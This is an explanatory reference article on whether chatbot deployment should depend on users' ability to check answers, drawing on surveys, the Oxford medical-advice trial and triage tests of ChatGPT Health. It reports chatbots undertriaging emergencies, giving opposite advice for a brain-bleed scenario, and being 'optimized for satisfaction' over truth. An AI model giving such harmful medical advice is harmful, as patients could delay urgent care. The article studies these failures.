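# Matching AI deployment to how well users can check the answers they get

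## What it means for a user to check an answer

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask LLM chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about medicines, contracts and tax, as well as for recipes. Whoever offers such a chatbot has to decide which subjects it will cover and for which audiences. One proposed rule is to offer it where users can check its answers for themselves, and to hold it back, or at least take more care, where they cannot. The rule depends on checking ability, which is how likely a given user is to tell a wrong answer from a right one with the knowledge, time and sources they have.

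Two people who read the same answer can differ greatly in how well they can check it. Suppose a pharmacist and a retired bus driver each ask a chatbot whether someone on lisinopril, a common blood pressure tablet, can take ibuprofen for a bad back. The chatbot tells both of them yes, at the normal dose and with food. The pharmacist knows that the two drugs together can strain the kidneys, and that the danger grows if the patient also takes a diuretic, a tablet that makes the body shed water. She sees within seconds that the reply leaves out diuretics. The driver takes a diuretic, but he finds the reply fluent and reassuring and doesn't notice the omission. He could still read the leaflet in the box, search the web or phone a pharmacy. Taking the ibuprofen to see what happens would be a poor check, because kidneys can deteriorate for some time before a person feels anything.

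### Four ways of checking

The pharmacist checked the answer by knowing the subject. This is quick, takes no extra effort at the time, and can expose what an answer omits as well as what it gets wrong. But people misjudge how much they know. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. They made that answer wrong half of the time. When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt familiar with the topic did worse, other things equal, than people who did not. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, 56% of adults, and 69% of those who used AI for health questions at least monthly, felt confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. The poll measured their confidence, which may not match their ability. Expertise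 does not guarantee a reliable check either, since wrong AI recommendations have misled physicians in experiments.

Most people seem to understand checking as consulting an independent source. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Respondents most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people on the internet had written. Few compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was.

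Users can't catch a chatbot's mistake by consulting a source that makes the same mistake, and they can easily come across one. Yazan and colleagues chose their chatbot's wrong answers from the misleading answers that appeared most often in search results, and opening ordinary web pages did not make participants more accurate. Opening a second AI tool did, but the gain was clear only on questions the first chatbot had answered correctly.

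A user can also check an answer by trying it out. This works well when the result comes quickly, the user can recognize failure, and failure does little harm. For example, a user can test a spreadsheet formula on a column whose total they already know. Trying the answer out works badly for the ibuprofen question, and for a tax deduction that an inspector may not look at for three years.

The last way to check an answer is to ask someone qualified, and it is the only one of the four that requires almost no knowledge from the user. The driver who phones a pharmacy relies on the pharmacist's ability to check the answer. In an earlier KFF (2026) poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional. The poll did not establish whether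 they did so to check the chatbot's advice or would have gone anyway.

### Being able to check and actually checking

A person may be able to check an answer and still not do so. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people handle plausible but false AI output, distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, and even a careful comparison can miss an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision, which a person may do despite doubting it.

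Surveys on how often people check AI answers give very different results, probably in large part because they word the question differently. In a May 2025 survey of 1,000 people by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% checked some of the time, 3.9% never did and 1.4% always did. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) asked people to tick the kinds of output they "always verify"; 68.0% ticked factual content and 51.6% ticked numbers. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) found that 84.6% of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria cross-checked answers with an outside source, typically just one, though the sample was young and highly educated. By contrast, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees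 relied on AI output without checking it.

The surveys suggest that most people check now and then and very few check every time, but they cannot show whether people check the answers that happen to be wrong. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues can, because a browser extension logged which pages the participants opened, and a search button sat directly below each chatbot answer. Checking was mostly a habit that people brought with them. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted non-AI websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference. The strongest predictor of checking was how far the person trusted chatbots in general, though people also checked a little more often when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot.

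All 63 of the people who never looked had a search engine one click away, so a developer who applied the rule by asking only whether users *can* check would have counted them as able. The experiment is limited, though, because the questions were trivia and a right answer earned ten pence. People may well take more trouble over questions about their own health, and 38.9% of respondents in the survey by Warren and colleagues gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking.

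The form of the output also seems to affect whether users check it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, and compared those in which Claude produced something like a document, an app or code with those in which it did not. Users who received such a product were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Some of them may have tested the product elsewhere, where Anthropic could not observe it.

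### What checking costs

The time it takes to check answers deters some users but not others. A chatbot replies in seconds, while reading a leaflet or comparing three websites takes minutes, so users who checked everything would lose much of the time the assistant had saved them. They would also be checking constantly. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed was happy to click on a source in principle, but not when "in a rush", because of the extra work. In their larger survey, opinion on whether fact-checking takes too much time averaged 2.92 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

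Money is the harder barrier, especially for the fourth way of checking. In the earlier KFF poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health advice said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% cited cost. Those who cited cost could not afford to ask a doctor, so they cannot have one check the chatbot's answer either.

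Even checking an answer with a web search costs money where mobile data is expensive. In the study by Oyemike and colleagues, 80.7% of users with slow or weak connections cross-checked answers, compared with 87.2% of other users. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is plausible that a poor connection discourages checking, since users need the same connection to reach a second source.

### Three versions of the rule

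People who agree that checking ability should guide deployment can still mean quite different things by it.

Under a strict version, the developer withholds a domain from people who cannot check answers in it. The pharmacist gets answers about drug interactions, perhaps after proving a professional registration, and the driver gets a refusal and a suggestion to call a pharmacy. This rule is easy to state and fairly easy to audit, but it sorts people by group, and the habits described above vary within any group. It also withholds all the right answers along with the wrong ones from people who may have nobody else to ask.

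In a graduated version, the developer considers how well users can check answers alongside how often the assistant is wrong, how bad the errors are, and what users would otherwise do. The assistant might then give the driver general information on painkillers but not a yes-or-no answer about the driver's own combination of drugs. This version fits the facts better but is less predictable, because a company that may weigh four factors can usually find a weighting that favors launch.

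The third version keeps access open and requires the developer to make answers easier to check. The reply to the driver would quote the relevant line of the leaflet, link to it, and say that the answer changes for anyone on a diuretic. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred the exact passage behind a claim to a link alone. Whether this works depends on the kind of aid. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that sources make checking easier, that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge, and that general warnings about possible errors have the weakest effects. A developer could therefore technically meet this requirement by adding a disclaimer, with almost no effect.

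### A model of the harm

Researchers who study how people use automated advice define *overreliance* as accepting or acting on a wrong answer, and *underreliance* as rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. It takes more than general caution, because a user who rejects every answer never overrelies but gets no use out of the assistant. *Automation bias*, one possible cause of overreliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of using one's own judgment. For example, a pharmacist whose software normally warns of drug interactions may assume a prescription is safe because no warning appeared.

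A simple model, this reference's own illustration, puts these pieces together:

> Harm from wrong answers = error rate × chance the error goes uncaught × chance the user acts on it × severity

The chance that an error goes uncaught takes in both the user who could not have found it and the user who could have and never looked. Underreliance needs a term of its own:

> Loss from rejected right answers = share of answers that are right × chance the user rejects a right answer × value of that answer

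The two add up to the harm from mistakes with the assistant, and one could also count the time spent checking. That total means little unless it is compared with the harm from mistakes without the assistant, when the user would have searched the web, asked a relative, paid a professional or done nothing. A randomized trial at Oxford, which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, made this comparison for medical advice between chatbot users and people left to their usual resources.

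In a hypothetical example, one system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 70% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and users miss 30 of them. A second system is wrong 2% of the time and its users catch none of the errors, so they miss all 20 in 1,000 answers. The strict version of the rule favors the first system because its users can check its answers. But the second system does less harm if the errors are equally severe and people act on uncaught errors equally often.

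The second system makes a fifth as many errors, so the first system's users would have to catch more than 80% of theirs to come out ahead. The second system would still be worse if its errors were on average more than one and a half times as damaging. Underreliance, by contrast, favors the second system. If the first system's users are wary and also reject one in twenty of the 900 right answers, they lose 45 good answers in order to stop 70 bad ones. The comparison with no assistant depends on where the driver would otherwise get advice. Both systems let through fewer errors than a neighbor whose advice would lead to 60 mistakes in 1,000, but more than a pharmacist who would make five.

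The error rate and the catch rate are probably related, although the example treats them as independent. As a system improves, the mistakes that anyone could spot are likely to disappear first. Yazan and colleagues ran into this while designing their experiment. They had planned to use questions that chatbots were known to fail, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so they had to write new ones around conflicting sources and easily missed details. A quick web search also misleads on these questions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quotes Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, who calls these systems "plausibility engines" because their makers optimize for things like speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth.

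Users may find errors harder to notice when errors are rare, because people miss more targets when targets are scarce, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Taking a majority vote among several students increased the misses in the 10% condition, because the typical vote on a cancerous image was already more likely to be wrong than right. Checking a chatbot's answer is a different task from classifying cells, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

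More accurate systems also give users fewer reasons to check. In *Verification Without Distrust*, people most often mentioned mathematical errors and made-up references as triggers for checking. In the survey by Oyemike and colleagues, 91.5% of those who complained of wrong, misleading or unsourced answers cross-checked, compared with 80.8% of those who did not complain. This correlation may arise because careful people notice more errors. But if bad experiences do keep people checking, they will gradually check less as systems become more accurate, and a developer cannot assume that the 70% catch rate measured on an old model will hold for its successor.

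## The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of a patient and asked them what the patient should do. Some participants had a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots were good at naming the patient's likely condition when the researchers questioned them directly. But participants who used a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than those who did not, and no better at choosing what to do.

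### How the trial worked

Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they agreed on the best *disposition*, or course of action, for the symptoms in each. The options, from least to most urgent, were self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. The patients' conditions included a common cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding on the surface of the brain. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed what each patient might have, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key. Every scenario also contained irrelevant details, such as the patient's degree course, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

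The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. In the control group, most people used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers stopped collecting responses at 600 per group. For each scenario, the participant chose a disposition and named every condition that had influenced the choice. The researchers marked this list correct if it included at least one condition from the answer key, so adding a wrong guess did not lower the score.

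### What happened to accuracy

Given the full text of a scenario, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their responses and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so at most about 48% of the control group's responses named one.

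The four groups did not differ measurably on disposition. Overall, 43.0% of responses were correct (±2.0 percentage points), compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The table breaks the results down by model, with 95% confidence intervals where Bean and colleagues state them in figures.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
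|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% ± 6.2 | 67.0% ± 6.1 | 73.2% ± 5.7 | – |
| Relevant conditions per final answer | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

The models were wrong about disposition in more than 40% of cases. Participants would have scored only about 13 points higher if they had always copied the model's choice. The gap on conditions is much harder to excuse, because the models could nearly always name a correct condition, but most of their users finished without one.

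In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, a GP and the study's lead medical practitioner, warns that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". Chatbot users often chose the wrong level of care, but so did participants without chatbots. Under the strict version of the rule, developers would have withheld chatbots from these users, who would have used search engines and the NHS website instead. They would have had a better idea of what was wrong with the patient, but would have been no better at choosing the right level of care.

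### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers kept transcripts, so they could check whether a relevant condition came up in each conversation. Averaged over the three models, one did in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models had the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the model had made a right suggestion, and by at least another 34 between the suggestion and the participant's answer.

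Much of the first loss seems to come from participants telling the model too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of these. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

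The models contributed too. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it expanded on an incidental phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia", and neglected the rest of the message. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate precisely how much of the 26 points was due to users and how much to models.

The second loss relates more directly to how well users can check answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct (95% confidence interval 32.3 to 35.9). Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct (36.3 to 41.4). Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' judgment added less than five percentage points.

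These averages imply that, per 100 conversations, the models made about 75 right suggestions and 146 wrong ones, and participants listed about 51 right conditions and 82 wrong ones in their final answers. If every condition they listed came from the chatbot, participants left out 44% of the wrong suggestions but also 32% of the right ones. Command R+ raised a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models are small, but they provide no evidence that better suggestions led to better answers.

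This is close to a direct measurement of how well people can check a chatbot's answers. The 38.7% probably reflects mostly how well they recognize a correct diagnosis from what they already know, because participants with a chatbot relied less on search engines than the control group did. They might have done better if they had looked up each suggestion or phoned a pharmacist. They also had little reason to make an effort, since the researchers paid them £2.25 each and nobody was actually ill.

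Participants had some awareness of their mistakes, since on average they reported more confidence in their assessments of urgency when those were right. But those who used a chatbot do not seem to have realized how little it had helped. One participant justified a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident", and the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

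### Opposite advice for the same brain bleed

Users cannot see how a chatbot would have replied to a slightly different message. Two participants given the subarachnoid hemorrhage scenario each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency. The messages were nearly identical, except that only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of a brain bleed. That detail may explain the different advice. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency, so resting in the dark was bad advice in either case. That advice is roughly what a person with a migraine would expect to hear, and a participant without medical knowledge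 had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Doctors seem to be less affected than chatbots by how patients word things. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions in a more colorful or more anxious tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender, and compared the recommendations of doctors and five models. On cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same after the rewriting, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. All five models are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to tone.

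Some participants in the Oxford trial corrected a model. In a scenario about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Another participant seems to have deliberately withheld a fact and used it later to test the conditions the model had suggested. This check needs no outside source, but it works only if the user knows which fact would distinguish one condition from another.

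### Why exam scores and simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues examined whether such a test would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical licensing questions from the MedQA collection, all of which mentioned conditions relevant to the trial's scenarios. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how participants did on the same topics. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

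An exam question supplies the relevant facts in medical language and offers a short list of answers. Participants in the trial missed right answers at two steps that such a question leaves out: deciding which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe.

Simulated patients predicted people's results poorly, even though holding a conversation ought to make them more realistic. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and to have no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, well above the human participants. Their results also varied much less, and in 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success on a scenario only weakly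 predicted how often people chose the right disposition in it, and did not predict how often people named a relevant condition.

A likely explanation is that GPT-4o still had its medical knowledge after being told to have none, so it could mention the key symptom and recognize the right diagnosis when the other model suggested it. A developer who wants to know how many errors users catch therefore has to test with real people.

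### The trial's age and setting

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. The comparison group is also dated, because AI summaries in search results were in limited use in 2024, and people told to search the web today would probably read a good deal of LLM output. The scenarios were invented and covered common conditions. A person with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone working from a script, or might panic and describe it worse.

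### ChatGPT Health and the dispute over test format

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product, though without human users, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. ChatGPT Health is a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. That month, the researchers gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. They asked it for a triage recommendation, which rates how urgently a patient needs care, on a four-step scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department at once.

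ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising users to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. These responses covered only two situations, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none of 128 emergencies.

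Some of the asthma replies included evidence against their own advice. One described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but still advised that the patient could wait. A respiratory nurse would probably notice the contradiction, but most patients would not. The researchers also found a failure that no user could notice. In one case of a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, it appeared in none of 16.

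OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it continually updates the model, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. The complaint about realism has some merit, because the prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six other models. With the original prompt, the models undertriaged the emergency cases in 17% of responses. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but required a single-letter answer, it was 21%. In an earlier version of the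 paper, they argued that natural wording corrects the models' triage, but they no longer claim this in general.

Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage advised the patient to get medical attention the same day. Many also gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test came back high. A clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled free-text answers as safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they concede that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Still, their results cast doubt on 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use.

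The Oxford findings count against their defense of conditional advice, however. A patient who is told to go to hospital if ketones are high has to get a test, read it correctly and act on the result. The Oxford participants often failed to pass on symptoms written down in front of them.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, explain the missed emergencies differently. They distinguish a model's estimate of how likely an emergency is from its tolerance for false alarms. In the original test, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of patients without emergencies to the emergency department. Other models, given the same cases, caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

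The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. It caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in false alarms. They could not test this on ChatGPT Health because the January version is no longer accessible. If the explanation is right, a developer can prevent some of the most dangerous errors with a plain instruction, which is much easier than teaching millions of users to spot them.

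### How often current models give harmful advice

The widest recent comparison of error rates uses questions from doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built from 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. The 2026 version covers 20 recent LLMs and 4 clinical AI tools. Following a system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

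More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test or treatment the patient needed. Like the driver who asked about ibuprofen, patients can easily miss an omission, and looking up every statement in the answer will not reveal it. The cases also came with a physician's notes, which usually contain more information than a layperson's question would.

Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians work through cases with and without AI assistance, in randomized order. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable recommendations it had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. These omissions resemble the second loss in the Oxford trial, but unlike that trial's participants, the physicians gained something overall.

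Error rates on questions closer to what patients ask depend heavily on the subject. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions unsafe. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions and reports that ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In high-risk scenarios, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%.

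The opposite error appeared in psychiatric cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 missed none of 28 emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 42.9% of all cases, and on average it recommended care that was too urgent. The older GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, scored 42.0% on the same cases.

### Whether newer models would change the result

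Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford design with newer general-purpose chatbots. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found that the evidence on chatbots for assessing symptoms and managing self-care consisted mainly of people's own reports, along with ratings of the chatbots' output. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, but their chatbot was made specially for primary care, so the trial is weak evidence about the general assistants most people have on their phones.

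Newer models could recover some of the first loss by asking for the facts that users leave out, but a small demonstration suggests that they do not yet do this reliably. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient, who wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, but none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication.

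A system designed to interview patients can do much better, at least under supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5, interviewed 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked follow-up questions, summarized their answers and invited corrections. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The study had no control group, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. The patients also never had to decide for themselves which suggestion to believe. A physician watched every conversation live and corrected any errors afterwards, and each patient then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner who could read the transcript.

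## Whether patients can tell good medical answers from bad ones

The Oxford participants had to get an answer from a chatbot before they could judge it. In 2025, *NEJM AI* published a simpler test of checking ability, in which 300 people who were not medical experts rated finished answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online healthcare platform. The rest came from an LLM, and physicians had labeled them as high or low in accuracy.

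Participants' guesses about whether a doctor or the LLM had written an answer were close to chance. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors', if not higher, and were about as willing to follow them. Some of the low-accuracy answers gave potentially harmful advice, and some would have led people to seek care they did not need.

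A patient doesn't need to know who wrote an answer, so the failed guesses about authorship matter less than the ratings. The ratings seem to have followed accuracy a little, since the accurate AI answers scored above the doctors' and the inaccurate ones scored about level with them. But people act on what doctors tell them, so an inaccurate answer that scores level with a doctor's is likely to do harm. The AI answers came from an early model. Current models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to notice.

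### A newer test with right and wrong advice

A small survey from August 2025 comes close to measuring how often people catch wrong medical answers. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. There were three exchanges for each of five health problems, two with right answers and one with a wrong answer. The researchers had an AI tool write the deliberately wrong answers, and they classified the answers themselves without asking a clinician. The table shows how participants judged the answers, with averages calculated from the published counts.

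| Chatbot answer | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Wrong: child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Wrong: rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Wrong: chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong: headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |
| Average of the five wrong answers | 57.9% | 19.5% | 22.6% |
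| Average of the ten right answers | 13.6% | 11.2% | 75.2% |

These people could tell right answers from wrong ones to a fair degree, which is more encouraging than the *NEJM AI* result. They still caught fewer errors than the 70% assumed in the earlier worked example, even though they were asked about accuracy in the questionnaire every time. A person reading a chatbot's reply at home gets no such prompt. They also rated about one in seven correct answers as inaccurate.

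Some wrong answers were much more obvious than others. Three-quarters of participants rejected the one that told users to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". The headache answer attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. More than a third thought it accurate, probably because they would have guessed eye strain themselves. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that false reassurance is easier to detect when the danger is widely known, which fits their result for fever but not for chest pain.

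People seem to judge medical advice partly by whether it matches what they expected. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) gave 1,502 US adults advice labeled as coming from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some participants read intuitive advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but ran against common expectations, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found the intuitive advice more credible, and the difference was larger for chest discomfort than for a question about diet and cholesterol. Intuitiveness had about as large an effect as the source, and sometimes a larger one.

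Someone who judges advice by whether it fits what they already believe will reject some surprising truths and accept errors that match their beliefs. General distrust of AI may not protect them either. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers warned people in advance that AI was an unreliable source. The warning lowered trust in AI, but the AI's false statements influenced people's reasoning just as much.

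### How researchers measure health literacy

Health literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information, is the obvious candidate for predicting who will catch a wrong answer. If it does predict this, a developer could in principle test users for it. Most surveys measure health literacy by asking people how easy or difficult they find various tasks. Others test people directly. In the Newest Vital Sign, for example, people answer questions about a nutrition label. *Sociodemographic disparities in health literacy among American adults* (Bellows, Berry and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare social groups in a 2022 online survey of 2,829 US adults.

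National estimates of health literacy differ so much that they reflect how it is measured as much as the people surveyed. Jordan and Löbl (2026), in *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany*, surveyed 26,817 adults with a twelve-question self-report form, the HLS19-Q12, and put about 81% in the lower category. *Factors associated with limited health literacy in a culturally diverse population* used the same form in Finland and found limited health literacy in 15% of the general population and 42% of people of migrant origin. It is hard to believe that Germans are five times as likely as Finns to struggle with health information, so the two teams probably used different cutoffs.

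About six in ten adults in South Korea had adequate self-reported health literacy in 2023, according to *Health literacy in Korea*. The survey also included a question that tested knowledge, and the two measures agreed for only 68.9% of people. If 60% had passed each measure and the two were unrelated, they would have agreed for 52% of people by chance.

The US national assessment of adult health literacy, which dates from 2003, gave adults real tasks and sorted them into four levels. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) placed 53% at Intermediate, the second-highest level. Health researchers still often say that nearly 88% of US adults have inadequate health literacy, as *Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information* does. That figure probably comes from the 2003 assessment. If so, it must count the Intermediate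 group as inadequate, because the other three levels together made up only 47%.

Averaging across countries does not solve the problem. *Health literacy in healthy adults*, a systematic review, pooled 16 studies and estimated that 48.5% of healthy adults have inadequate health literacy, but it also reports that the field has no agreed standard measure. Roughly half is a reasonable guess for many populations, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

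### Whether health literacy, education or age predicts catching errors

The recent studies that measure health literacy or age alongside AI use mostly look at trust or at what people intend to do, neither of which shows whether they would catch a wrong answer. Reviews often assume, plausibly, that people with low health literacy are worse at spotting AI errors. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, for example, concludes that such patients "may struggle" to recognize whether an LLM's information is accurate.

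Denecke and Gabarron came closest to testing whether patients can tell good medical answers from bad ones, because their participants judged both right and wrong answers. They found that age and self-rated health literacy did not predict trust in the chatbot's advice. But they compared people's average trust across all 15 answers, which can hide whether someone trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones. A person who gives every answer 5 out of 7 has the same average as one who gives the ten right answers 6 and the five wrong ones 3. Only six of the 115 participants said they were not confident in understanding health information, too few to learn much about that group. The researchers did not ask about education.

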